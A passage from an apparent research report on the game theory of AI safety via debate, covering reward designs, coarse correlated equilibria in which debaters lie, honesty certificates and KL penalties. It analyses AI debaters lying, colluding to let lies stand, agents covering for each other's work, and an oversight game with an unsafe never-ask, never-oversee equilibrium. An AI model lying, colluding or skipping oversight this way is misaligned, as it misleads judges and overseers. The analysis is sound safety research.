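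Another option is to reward each debater with the difference between its own payoff and its opponent's. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) notes that this turns any two-player game into a zero-sum one, but does so by changing what the players want. In the example, Bob would get −0.2 by conceding answer 1 and −0.1 by refuting it, so he would refute it. The change works because a switch in the verdict now counts twice, once as Bob's gain and once as Alice's loss, while the length charge on his words stays the same. This also weakens the length charge relative to winning.

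### Rewards with a real shared part

Other rewards are designed to make the total vary. In the table below, p is Alice's chance of winning, q is the chance that the verdict is correct, and t is the chance of a draw. Except in the two rows that mention draws, every debate has one winner.

| Reward | Alice's payoff | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Win only | p | 1 |
| Bonus β to both for a correct verdict | p + βq | 1 + 2βq |
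| Bonus to both for a confident verdict | p + β·max(p, 1 − p) | 1 + 2β·max(p, 1 − p) |
| A draw pays each debater d | p + dt | 1 + (2d − 1)t |
| A win pays 1, a loss −2, a draw 0 | p − 2(1 − p − t) | −(1 − t) |

A bonus β given to both debaters when the verdict is correct can help honesty. Suppose the judge from the first table in this report, who picks an honest debater over a liar seven times in ten, is always right when both debaters are honest and always wrong when both lie. The advantage of honesty over lying then rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.3β against an honest opponent and to 0.2 + 0.7β against a liar. The game is now general-sum, but dishonesty is still strictly dominated, and by a wider margin than before. However, giving this bonus requires knowing the right answers, and debate is meant to work without them.

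**Confident verdicts.** To calculate this bonus, the developer needs only the judge's probability p that Alice argued better. The bonus grows as the verdict becomes more lopsided, so a debater who is behind gains something by losing clearly. With the same judge, the advantage of honesty against an honest opponent shrinks from 0.2 to 0.2(1 − β). At β = 0.5 it is 0.1, and above β = 1 a debater does better by lying and losing. If the bonus instead depends on how sure the judge is of the answer, two debaters who tell the same plausible lie may both receive it, much as in the game with the agreement bonus.

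**Draws.** The debaters' total reward stays constant only if a draw pays each of them 1/2. Demski's post, discussed below, quotes an argument by Vojtech Kovarik against making both debaters lose when a debate is inconclusive. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing out the flaw would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. On one reading of these numbers, the debater wins 55% of the time instead of 50% when the judge is not confused. If a draw pays 1/2, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, against 0.5 for staying silent. If both debaters lose, it is worth only 0.495, so the debater keeps quiet. Any draw payoff above 0.05 would make the debater speak up in this example, so the argument supports not penalising draws heavily more than it supports keeping the sum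 exactly constant.

**Harsh losses.** If every debate has exactly one winner, punishing a loss more than a win is rewarded makes no difference, because the total payoff is constant. For example, payoffs of 1 and −2 always add up to −1. The harsher penalty matters if a debate can end without a loser, because both debaters then gain on average from avoiding a decision.

Some researchers want debaters to have a shared interest. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes debaters that invent evidence or feign confidence to win, and proposes a non-zero-sum protocol in which they work together to inform the judge. In its theoretical model, messages from competing debaters give the judge no useful information, while collaborating debaters bring out missing evidence and keep a record of their disagreements. This benefit depends on the debaters having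 a common interest in informing the judge. If they are instead rewarded for the judge's confidence, they share an interest in convincing it, even when it is poorly informed.

### The argument over Demski's scoring rule

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposes a debate in which the judge scores every turn. A debater gets 1 point for a convincing refutation of the previous statement, and its opponent loses 2. A debater that concedes gets 0. If Alice makes A successful refutations and Bob makes B, then

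u₁ = A − 2B = 1.5(A − B) − 0.5(A + B)

u₂ = B − 2A = 1.5(B − A) − 0.5(A + B).

The shared part is −0.5(A + B), so every refutation lowers each debater's score by half a point, in addition to its effect on the competitive part. In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for the office. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, and the second concedes. Each AI made one successful refutation, so both score −1. If the second had conceded at once, both would have scored 0.

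Demski wanted a debater that has lost the argument to concede honestly, and he assumed that every dishonest argument has a convincing refutation. Suppose a beaten debater gains 1 point by convincing the judge with a dishonest reply, and with probability e the debate ends before the opponent can refute it. If the debater loses 1 point when refuted, the reply is worth 1 − (1 − e) = e on average, which is positive whenever e is above 0. If the debater loses 2 points instead, the reply is worth 1 − 2(1 − e) = 2e − 1, which is negative when e is below 1/2.

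Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised several objections in the comments. One was that ordinary zero-sum scoring already favours honesty if honest arguments eventually reach a point that nobody can convincingly refute. The honest side then wins if the debate is long enough, even if a dishonest opponent keeps arguing.

Shah also argued that Demski's rule could make things worse if honest arguments have convincing but dishonest refutations. The first debater could open with a lie, and the second might concede because an honest objection would risk losing 2 points. Shah pointed out that if every argument has a convincing refutation, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones.

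Demski largely accepted this and added a note to the post conceding that it gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. He maintained that training could still favour honesty, because convincing refutations of honest arguments, even if they always exist, may be harder to find than refutations of lies. That may be true, but the same difference in difficulty would help zero-sum debate too.

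Debaters might also collude if their rewards are not zero-sum. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that they may then follow the principle "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". When a commenter raised this worry, Demski replied that the commenter was treating the training process too much like a person. Models trained myopically on a prisoner's dilemma, with each choice rewarded only for its immediate results, learn to defect because defecting earns more reward whatever the other player does. He accepted that other training methods could produce collusion and would have to be avoided. He also accepted that a model might develop its own goals and collude to pursue them, but considered this a more general problem.

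Demski is right about the prisoner's dilemma, as the example with long and short statements showed, but his scoring rule creates a different game. Suppose Alice has lied, and Bob's honest refutation would convince the judge with probability s but would itself be refuted with probability r. Refuting her is worth s − 2r to Bob, and conceding is worth 0. If s = 0.9 and r = 0.5, refuting is worth −0.1, so he earns more by letting the lie stand. He has this incentive even without a pact with Alice or a plan for later rounds, because the calculation covers only his statement and the next one, which is what Demski's myopic training would reward.

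*PROVE* (2026) describes a similar problem among language-model agents that check each other's work. Suppose an agent has no evidence about a piece of work that is correct with probability p. Accepting it earns 1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is not, where λ is an extra penalty for harm. Rejecting it earns −1 if the work is correct and 1 if it is not. Accepting without evidence then pays more whenever

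p > (2 + λ)/(4 + λ).

With no extra penalty, the threshold is 1/2. If the work is correct 80% of the time, λ must exceed 6 before rejecting earns a higher reward, and according to the paper, a large λ lets rare harmful events dominate the variation in reward. The paper reports that agents learning from feedback within a conversation drift toward this kind of acceptance, which it calls collusion. The model's weights don't change during this learning, so the result is only indirect evidence about debate training, but it supports the point that myopic learners can end up covering for each other when each gains from it.

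### A general-sum oversight game that still converges

Convergence to a Nash equilibrium also holds in some games that are not zero-sum. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an AI agent and a human overseer who choose at the same time. The agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), and the human either lets it proceed ("trust") or steps in ("oversee"). The human can change the agent's action only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

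Their condition is that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that a single function Φ, the potential, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes policy while the other's stays fixed, the change in that player's long-run payoff equals the change in Φ:

V_i(new policy) − V_i(old policy) = Φ(new policy) − Φ(old policy).

If this holds from every starting state, independent policy gradient converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In this method, each player adjusts its own policy toward higher reward, so roughly speaking, both players are increasing the same function. Their payoffs can differ, because each can include a term that depends only on the other player's policy. That term cancels for the same reason as the imagined payments in the length-charge proof.

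Overman and Bayati also prove that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some state, the human cannot lose from the switch. This needs a further assumption, that the part of the human's payoff outside Φ does not fall when the agent stops asking. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward:

R = −λ·[unsafe action] − c_ask·[agent asks] − c_over·[human oversees],

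where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If the rewards also contain private parts of size at most κ per step, the human can lose from the switch, but by no more than 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor on future rewards. This bound can be loose. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 4.

Convergence to a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee a safe outcome. With the shared reward, the agent never asking and the human never overseeing is an equilibrium however large λ is. If the human never oversees, asking lowers the reward without changing the outcome, and so does overseeing an agent that never asks. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe policy with the least possible oversight is stable if the players may switch only to other safe policies, and that a large enough λ can make this restriction unnecessary. But neither result excludes the unsafe equilibrium.

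Their experiments did not reach that outcome. In a grid world with lava, the unsafe base policy walked through three lava regions, while the trained pair reached the goal without touching any. At the start of training, the agent asked and the human oversaw about half the time. The penalty was 50 for a violation and 0.1 for asking, so when an action is sure to cause a violation, asking gives a higher expected reward if the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time. The players therefore started far above that threshold. In a second experiment, two language models of about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human, with no real people involved, in simulated tasks with tools such as email and payment services. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones.

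Debates rarely meet the condition for a potential game. For two players who each choose a strategy once, the definition in Hwang and Rey-Bellet requires the competitive part to be a function of Alice's strategy plus a function of Bob's. The game with the 0.3 bonus satisfies this, because honesty adds 0.2 to a debater's competitive part whatever the opponent does. Policy gradient would therefore converge to a Nash equilibrium in that game, but both debaters lying is one of its equilibria. When the verdict is the only competitive reward, a debate meets the condition only if a statement changes Alice's chance of winning by the same amount whatever Bob says. A rebuttal that works against one claim but not another violates this, and debate relies on such rebuttals to expose lies.

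## Dishonest outcomes that a coarse correlated equilibrium allows and no Nash equilibrium contains

Once a debate reward has a shared part, showing that every Nash equilibrium is honest no longer rules out dishonest outcomes from training. Debaters with no external regret may lie in every round, even though each lie earns less than an honest argument would have in its place.

### An equilibrium of dominated strategies

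Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a CCE can put all its probability on strictly dominated strategies. In their example, two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if their choices match. Each option also has a duplicate, A⁻ or B⁻, that works the same way but lowers its user's payoff by c. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| | Other plays A or A⁻ | Other plays B or B⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
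| **A⁻** | 1 − c | −c |
| **B** | 0 | 1 |
| **B⁻** | −c | 1 − c |

A⁻ always earns c less than A, and B⁻ always earns c less than B, so the duplicates are strictly dominated. Now suppose both players play A⁻ when a fair coin lands heads and B⁻ when it lands tails. Each earns 1 − c every time. A player who commits to A before the toss avoids the penalty but matches the other player only half the time, and so earns 1/2 on average. Committing to B earns the same, and committing to a duplicate earns less. The coin-toss arrangement is therefore a CCE whenever 1 − c ≥ 1/2, or c ≤ 1/2.

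*The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) works through the case c = 1/3. The players make an avoidable mistake in every round, yet each earns 2/3. The best fixed strategy would earn 1/2, so external regret is −1/6.

This is possible because a player who commits in advance avoids the penalty but loses the coordination, which is worth more. A player who heard its part first could avoid the penalty and keep the coordination, so the coin toss is not a correlated equilibrium.

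A second example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk shows that fully shared rewards do not prevent the problem. The two players always earn the same amount, which depends on their choices:

| Choices | Each player earns |
|---|---|
| Both A | 2 |
| Both B | 0 |
| Both C | −2 |
| One A, one B | 1 |
| One B, one C | −1 |
| One A, one C | −4 |

B always does better than C, and once nobody plays C, A always does better than B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play A and earn 2. But if they play (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C) a third of the time each, they average 0. A player who committed to A instead would earn −1/3, to B would earn 0, and to C would earn −7/3. None of these is better than 0, so this is also a CCE. Because the players have identical payoffs, this is a potential game, where policy gradient converges to a Nash equilibrium, but not every no-regret learner does.

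Moulin and Vial had already studied the same set of distributions in 1978, under the name "weak correlated equilibria". Their paper contains a game in which some of these equilibria give positive probability to a strictly dominated strategy.

### A debate in which both sides lie

To turn the duplicates into lies, consider an invented debate in which each debater makes two choices. One is a framing: in the vacation debate, Alice and Bob might argue about cost (framing A) or about travel time (framing B). The other is whether to argue honestly. The developer pays both debaters a bonus λ if their framings match, since a judge can more easily compare arguments about the same thing. The rest of the reward comes from the verdict:

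u₁ = λ·[framings match] + e·(h₁ − h₂)

u₂ = λ·[framings match] + e·(h₂ − h₁),

where the bracket is 1 if the framings match and 0 otherwise, and h is 1 for an honest debater and 0 for a dishonest one. With e = 0.2, the second term describes the judge from the first table in this report, apart from a constant of 0.5.

A debater who replaces a lie with an honest argument in the same framing always gains e, the honest edge. Lying is therefore strictly dominated, so no Nash equilibrium contains it. No correlated equilibrium contains it either, because a debater told to lie in framing A would do better by arguing honestly in that framing.

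Suppose λ = 0.3 and e = 0.1, and a coin toss tells both debaters to lie in A or both to lie in B. Alice's options are:

| Alice's plan | Bob lies in A | Bob lies in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the coin | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always honest in A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Always honest in B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Always lie in A | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Always lie in B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Honest in the framing the coin picks | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

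Following the coin beats all four fixed strategies, so this is a CCE in which both debaters always lie. The last plan beats following the coin, but it needs the coin's result, so external regret does not count it. In general, following the coin earns λ and committing to honesty earns λ/2 + e, so the coin toss is a CCE whenever e ≤ λ/2.

This outcome differs from the agreements to stay silent that critics of general-sum debate usually worry about, because the debaters have no incentive to collude on lies. The bonus does not reward lying, and two honest debaters who match framings also get 0.3 each. But low external regret does not guarantee that the debaters will learn to stop lying while keeping the bonus.

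The equilibrium doesn't depend on a tie, because every fixed strategy earns at least 0.05 less than following the coin. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (2022) calls a CCE with such a margin "strong" and argues that it is more self-enforcing and so more likely to occur. That argument is weaker in this debate, because a debater that can tell which way the coin fell gains 0.1 by being honest.

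### How much dishonesty fits

A bonus too small to support constant lying can still support some lying. Let μ be any CCE of this debate, m the probability under μ that the framings match, and d₁ and d₂ the probabilities under μ that Alice and Bob lie.

1. Alice's average payoff is λm + e(d₂ − d₁).
2. Suppose she instead commits to honesty and picks her framing with a coin of her own. She matches Bob half the time whatever he does, so she earns λ/2 + e·d₂.
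3. This is an average of two fixed strategies, and neither can gain in a CCE. So λ/2 + e·d₂ ≤ λm + e(d₂ − d₁), which simplifies to e·d₁ ≤ λ(m − 1/2).
4. The same steps for Bob give e·d₂ ≤ λ(m − 1/2). Adding the two conditions and dividing by 2e gives a dishonest share of at most (λ/e)(m − 1/2), which is at most λ/2e because m cannot exceed 1.

Bob's lies cancel in step 3 because Alice gains the same amount from them whatever she does. The imagined payments in the length-charge proof cancel for the same reason. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (Ostrovski and van Strien, 2013) uses the same fact to identify games with the same best replies.

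The debaters can reach this limit. A coin picks their common framing, and with probability λ/2e both lie, while otherwise both are honest. If λ is at least 2e, they can lie all the time. The largest dishonest share over all CCEs is therefore

min(1, λ/2e).

With an honest edge of 0.1, this gives:

| Matching bonus λ | Largest dishonest share |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 100% |

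If each debater has average regret of at most ε instead of zero, the limit rises to (λ/2 + ε)/e. With λ = 0.02, e = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 20%. Half of that comes from incomplete learning and shrinks to zero as regret does, but the half due to λ remains however long the debaters train.

The maximum share of dishonest arguments rises with the number of framings. With K framings, a debater who picks one at random matches only one time in K, so the limit becomes λ(1 − 1/K)/e. For λ = e = 0.1, it is 50% with two framings and 90% with ten. With one framing it is zero, because the debaters get the bonus without having to coordinate. This is why a bonus of 0.1 was harmless in the earlier game, where each debater could only be honest or dishonest and the honest edge was 0.2. If the developer gives the same bonus for matching one of two framings, up to 25% of the arguments can be dishonest.

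Turn-taking can stop the debater who speaks second from lying. Suppose Bob hears Alice's framing before choosing his own, and his plan can depend only on that framing. "Be honest in whatever framing Alice chose" is then a single fixed strategy that keeps the bonus and gains the edge, so Bob never lies in any CCE. Alice can't use the same strategy because she speaks before hearing Bob's framing. She can still lie with probability up to λ/2e if Bob's plan in each round names the framing she is about to use, regardless of what he hears.

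This protection can fail if Bob's plan can also depend on whether Alice is honest, because he can then threaten to mismatch framings unless she tells a particular lie. When λ ≥ e, telling that lie gives her at least as high a payoff as honesty, and the lie is then part of a Nash equilibrium.

### A certificate of honesty

For any game with finitely many strategies, a linear program gives the largest dishonest share. This is a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Let s be an outcome, meaning a pair of strategies, and let d(s) be the fraction of the debaters who lie in it. Write

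gᵢₖ(s) = uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)

for what debater i would gain in outcome s by playing k instead, where s₋ᵢ is the other debater's strategy. The program chooses probabilities μ(s) to maximise

Σₛ μ(s)·d(s), subject to Σₛ μ(s)·gᵢₖ(s) ≤ 0 for every debater i and fixed strategy k.

The framing game has 16 outcomes and 8 such constraints, four for each debater. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, use programs of this kind to find a player's highest possible payoff in an equilibrium. Their programs grow only polynomially with the number of strategies, and replacing the player's payoff with d(s) in the objective doesn't change the constraints.

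That is still far too large for real debates. If each debater can choose among 2^1000 texts, there are 2^2000 outcomes. *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (Monnot and Piliouras, 2017) cites Barman and Ligett's result that finding a CCE with a higher total payoff than the worst one is NP-hard. Their result concerns many-player games with short rules but enormous payoff tables, so it does not contradict the result for games small enough to write out. It suggests that a short description of a game need not make its equilibria easy to search.

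**The dual.** Every linear program has a partner, its dual, which approaches the same number from the other side. In this case, the dual looks for a number B and weights wᵢₖ ≥ 0 such that, in every outcome s,

d(s) ≤ B + Σ wᵢₖ·gᵢₖ(s).

In a CCE, every average gain is zero or negative, so averaging this inequality over the CCE shows that the dishonest share is at most B. If average regret is at most ε, the share is at most B plus ε times the sum of the weights. The inequality is thus a certificate of honesty that anyone can check outcome by outcome, without knowing which equilibrium training will approach. By linear programming duality, the smallest B equals the largest dishonest share in any CCE, so the best possible bound always has a certificate.

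In the framing game with λ = e = 0.1, the constant B = 0.5 works with a weight of 2.5 on each debater's "honest in A" and "honest in B". If both debaters lie in A, each would gain 0.1 from being honest in A and nothing from being honest in B, because losing the bonus cancels the edge. The right-hand side is then 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 1, which equals the dishonest share in that outcome. If both are honest in A, each would lose 0.1 by switching to being honest in B, so the right-hand side is 0.5 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.

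A proof can also establish a certificate without listing the outcomes. It is enough to find one honest policy for each debater and show that, whatever both debaters do,

gain from switching to the honest policy ≥ e·[the debater lies] − b.

Averaging over a CCE then shows that the dishonest share is at most b/e. In the framing game, the policy is to be honest in a random framing, and b = λ/2.

This condition is stronger than dominance. Dishonesty is strictly dominated if each lie has an honest argument that beats it, and that argument can differ between lies. A certificate with b = 0 requires a single honest policy that does at least as well as every other strategy against every opponent and beats every lie by at least e. A designer who wants to exclude dishonest CCEs should therefore look for a single policy of this kind.

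**Smoothness.** Certificates of this form are familiar from work on total payoffs. Crippa, Gur and Light (2023), in *Equilibria in Repeated Games under No-Regret with Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe Roughgarden's smoothness argument. A game is smooth if there are non-negative numbers p and q such that, for all outcomes s and s*,

Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ p·Σᵢ uᵢ(s*) − q·Σᵢ uᵢ(s).

Let s* be the outcome with the highest total payoff, and let W be the average total payoff in a CCE. No player gains on average by committing to its part of s*, so the left side of the inequality, averaged over the CCE, is at most W. Hence W ≥ p·(highest total) − q·W, so W is at least p/(1 + q) of the highest total. Like the honesty certificate, this proof uses only fixed deviations, so it covers no-regret learners as well as Nash equilibria.

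However, a good smoothness bound does not imply honesty. In the framing game, two debaters who always lie in matching framings earn the highest possible total payoff, 2λ. A developer could therefore prove that training achieves 100% of the possible reward even though both models always lie.

Monnot and Piliouras compared the total cost of the worst CCE with that of the worst Nash equilibrium in games where players try to keep their costs low. When each player has two strategies, the worst CCE costs at most twice as much. If one player has three strategies, the ratio has no upper limit. In games with randomly generated costs, the two totals were often equal, and large ratios were rare.

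This is only mildly reassuring for debate. The study measured cost, not dishonesty, and random games rarely contain the near-duplicate strategies on which Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's example depends. Debates contain many of them, since a debater can often take an honest argument and change one figure.

### Games that are nearly zero-sum

When the shared part of the reward is small, its size alone gives a bound. Suppose each debater's payoff is always within δ of its payoff in some zero-sum game, and training has reached an ε-CCE μ of the actual game.

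1. In the zero-sum game, the payoff from following μ and the payoff from committing to k each differ from their actual values by at most δ. The gain from committing therefore rises by at most 2δ, so μ is an (ε + 2δ)-CCE of the zero-sum game.
2. In a zero-sum game, the duality gap of the marginals equals the sum of the two players' regrets. The debaters could therefore gain at most 4δ + 2ε in total by best replying to each other's marginals.

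As before, dividing the duality gap by twice the honest edge gives a limit on lying. If the edge in the zero-sum game is at least e, the dishonest share is at most

(2δ + ε)/e.

In the framing game, the bonus is either 0 or λ, so it is always within λ/2 of the constant λ/2. With δ = λ/2 and no regret, the bound is λ/e. The exact answer with K framings is λ(1 − 1/K)/e, which is half the bound when K = 2 and approaches the bound as K grows. A general bound that uses only δ and e therefore cannot be tighter.

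Only variation in the shared part counts towards δ. For example, the bonus for confident verdicts, β·max(p, 1 − p), lies between β/2 and β, so it is always within β/4 of a constant. If β = 0.04 and the verdict alone gives honesty an edge of at least 0.2, then δ = 0.01 and at most 10% of arguments can be dishonest in any CCE.

The true figure may be much lower than this bound. For example, if the debaters can only be honest or dishonest and the judge picks the honest one 70% of the time, dishonesty is strictly dominated even with this bonus, so no CCE contains any dishonesty. The bound is useful when a developer knows the size of the shared reward but not how debaters might coordinate on it.

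When the debaters speak simultaneously, a per-word penalty does not count towards δ either, though it can still loosen the bound by reducing the advantage of honesty.

### Where the correlation comes from

Each debater samples its own arguments, without a shared coin toss or private instructions from a mediator, so a coordinated equilibrium may seem to have no practical relevance.

The debaters' shared training history can replace the coin. *Tree Search for Simultaneous Move Games via Equilibrium Approximation* (2024) explains that learners acting independently in each round still respond to each other, which can correlate their average play. If both debaters favour framing A at one training step and framing B at the next, the step number serves as the coin. Self-play makes this easier because one model argues both sides, so both debaters always have the same policy.

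Dishonesty like that in the example can last only if the debaters' policies keep changing. If both policies converge, average play approaches independent choices from the two final policies. A CCE in which the players choose independently is a Nash equilibrium, so the debaters in the framing game would end up honest.

Reward curves might not show this movement. Two debaters who alternate between lying in A and lying in B earn λ in every round, so their rewards stay flat. A developer could instead check whether the arguments on the same questions keep changing between successive checkpoints. If they do, the developer would have reason not to treat flat rewards as evidence of a Nash equilibrium. The changes would not prove that the debaters are lying, since honest debaters can also alternate between framings.

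A developer also cannot remove the lies by breaking the correlation after training. Suppose it draws Alice's and Bob's policies from separate training steps. Their framings now match only half the time, but each debater lies as often as before. The dishonest share depends only on those two rates, so it stays the same. In the all-lying equilibrium, separate sampling halves the bonus, and every argument is still dishonest.

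### Every coarse correlated equilibrium is reachable

By the standard theorem, the average play of no-regret learners approaches the set of CCEs. Monnot and Piliouras prove that, conversely, for any CCE there are no-regret learners whose average play converges to it. Crippa and colleagues state that the set of CCEs is the smallest closed set that average play is certain to approach under all no-regret learners. Low external regret alone therefore cannot guarantee a dishonest share below the maximum found by the linear program.

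A pair of learners for the framing game shows how the proof works. With λ = 0.3 and e = 0.1, each debater follows three rules:

1. Lie in framing A in odd rounds and in framing B in even rounds.
2. After every round, calculate the total external regret so far.
3. If it ever exceeds 0.1, switch to Hedge for all remaining rounds.

When the two debaters play each other, they alternate framings in step forever. After the first round, each would have earned 0.1 more by being honest in A. Each further pair of rounds lowers this regret by 0.1, because staying honest in A would gain 0.1 in each round but lose the 0.3 bonus in one of them. Neither debater's regret ever exceeds 0.1, so neither departs from this pattern, and the dishonest share is 100%.

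To count as no-regret, each learner must also have low regret against every other opponent. A single round can add at most λ + e = 0.4 to total regret, so a debater's total regret is at most 0.5 when it switches to Hedge. With four strategies and payoffs that vary by at most 0.4 in a round, Hedge adds at most about 33 over 10,000 rounds. Average regret is then at most about 0.0034 against any opponent, and it approaches zero in longer runs if the debater tunes Hedge to the length of the run.

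In Crippa and colleagues' general construction, the players also cycle through the outcomes of the chosen equilibrium in proportion to their probabilities, and each switches to an ordinary no-regret rule when it detects a deviation. A player can detect a deviation without seeing the others' actions by comparing its own payoff with the payoff it should have received under the schedule.

The construction uses a rule that tells debaters to lie, and nobody would train debaters that way. It shows only what low regret permits, not whether standard algorithms ever behave this way. Low regret permits good outcomes too. Monnot and Piliouras also construct learners that have low regret against any opponent and converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium when they play each other. In the framing game, these learners would end up almost entirely honest. The method is impractical for debate, because the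 players first try out every combination of strategies, tell each other their payoffs through their moves, and then compute an equilibrium.

A stricter regret standard does not necessarily shrink the set of outcomes. Crippa and colleagues compare each player with the best sequence of strategies in hindsight, where the sequence may change strategy a limited number of times. Every coarse correlated equilibrium remains reachable even if this limit grows with the length of the run, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

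In the framing game, being honest in A in odd rounds and in B in even rounds would gain 0.1 every round, but that sequence changes strategy more often than the benchmark allows. The stricter standard does exclude slower patterns. If the debaters lied in A for the first half of training and in B for the second, a sequence with a single change would earn more than they did. Debaters can therefore meet the stricter standard by alternating faster, without lying any less.

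If a debater has no swap regret, that excludes the debater's own lies, because swap regret compares each lie with its honest counterpart in the same framing, but it doesn't exclude the opponent's. Brown and colleagues study equilibria in which the two players meet different regret standards, and prove that suitable learners can also reach each of these. Suppose Alice has no swap regret and Bob has only no external regret. Alice must be honest, but Bob can still lie with probability up to λ/2e in whichever framing she is using, because the limit on his lies depends on his own regret, not hers. To exclude every lie in this game, the developer would have to bring both debaters' swap regret to zero, which takes far more rounds than bringing their external regret to zero.

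## What a KL penalty changes

Debate training may include a KL penalty for moving a policy away from a reference model. When the debaters speak simultaneously and have separate policies, debate stays in the zero-sum case even though the penalty makes their total reward vary. If the penalty is strong enough, even a game with shared rewards has only one coarse correlated equilibrium. How often the debaters lie in that equilibrium depends on how honest the reference model is.

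### A charge on each debater's own policy

Suppose Alice's policy is x and her reference model is ρ. The penalty subtracts β·KL(x‖ρ) from her payoff, an amount that depends on her policy but not on Bob's. The imagined payments from the length-charge proof therefore work here too, so a zero-sum debate with the penalty added is still equivalent to a zero-sum game.

Unlike a length penalty, the KL penalty applies to a whole policy rather than to the single argument drawn from it. In this section, regret therefore compares a debater's payoff with that of the best fixed policy, both including the penalty, and a CCE is a joint distribution over policies. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) proves that the average policies of no-regret players approach a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game when the original game is zero-sum. The proof also needs KL divergence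 to be convex, so that the penalty on an averaged policy is never more than the average of the penalties on the policies that went into it.

Researchers who train language models on human preferences use the same structure. In Nash learning from human feedback, two policies each write a response, and each tries to write the one that people prefer. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the objective as

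V(x, y) = P(x beats y) − β·KL(x‖ρ) + β·KL(y‖ρ),

which one player maximises and the other minimises. The last term is the imagined payment, since it credits the first player with the second player's charge. This game has a unique equilibrium for any β above zero. *RSPO* (2025) extends the existence and uniqueness proof to other convex penalties. The penalty is not essential for convergence, however. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) gives a guarantee for optimistic multiplicative weights without one.

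### When debaters take turns

These results apply when Alice and Bob write their responses simultaneously. If Bob instead replies to Alice, his KL penalty depends partly on her opening, because it measures how far his reply policy departs from the reference model on that opening. As with length penalties, the imagined payments then no longer cancel, and the game has a shared part.

A KL penalty favours claims that the reference model rarely refutes, whether or not they are true. In the earlier example, Bob could refute or concede Alice's answer, and refuting it raised his chance of winning by 0.15. Suppose now that there is no length charge and β = 0.1, and that the reference model refutes answer 1 5% of the time and answer 2 50% of the time. Bob's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of refuting by exp(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5, so he refutes answer 1 only 19% of the time and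 answer 2 82% of the time. Alice then wins 57% of debates with answer 1 and 48% with answer 2. If her reference model gives the two answers equally often, she will give answer 1 about 72% of the time.

A small KL penalty weakens the zero-sum theorem only slightly. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest total penalty that the two debaters can incur. Each debater's payoff is within R/4 of its payoff in a game equivalent to a zero-sum one. By the argument for nearly zero-sum games, if each debater has regret of at most ε and the developer samples their policies from separate training steps, neither could gain more than R + 2ε by deviating. This bound is useful only if R is small. A policy that always gives a reply to which the reference model assigns probability 0.05 incurs a penalty of β·ln 20, or 0.3 when β = 0.1.

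*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) restores the constant sum by adding each player's charge to the opponent's payoff. In the example, this would reduce Alice's use of answer 1 only from 72% to 70%. Another option is to calculate Bob's charge on a fixed set of openings instead of the ones Alice chooses, so that it depends only on his policy. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) proved convergence for turn-based zero-sum games using penalties that depend only on a player's own strategy. When they instead penalised each decision separately, as reinforcement learning usually does, they observed convergence in experiments.

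### When only one equilibrium is left

Now suppose simultaneous debate allows shared rewards. Let A and B be the tables of payoffs that Alice and Bob receive before the KL penalty, and let s be the difference between the largest and smallest entries of A + B. In a constant-sum game, s = 0.

A regularised equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. In such an equilibrium (x*, y*), Alice's policy gives each argument a probability proportional to

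(its probability under the reference model) × exp(its average payoff against y* / β).

When the reference model gives every argument the same probability, the equilibrium under a KL penalty is called a quantal response equilibrium. Economists use it to describe players who choose better options more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best.

Suppose training has produced a joint distribution of policies x and y. The following steps show how far these policies can be from the regularised equilibrium:

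1. If Bob plays y*, the formula for x* implies that Alice loses exactly β·KL(x‖x*) by playing x instead.
2. If Bob plays y, her loss becomes β·KL(x‖x*) − (x − x*)ᵀA(y − y*). The last term is what she gains because her departure from equilibrium fits his.
3. Bob's loss has the same form, with B in place of A. Averaging over training and adding the two losses gives

   β·E[KL(x‖x*) + KL(y‖y*)] = E[(x − x*)ᵀ(A + B)(y − y*)] + total regret,

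   where total regret is measured against x* and y*.
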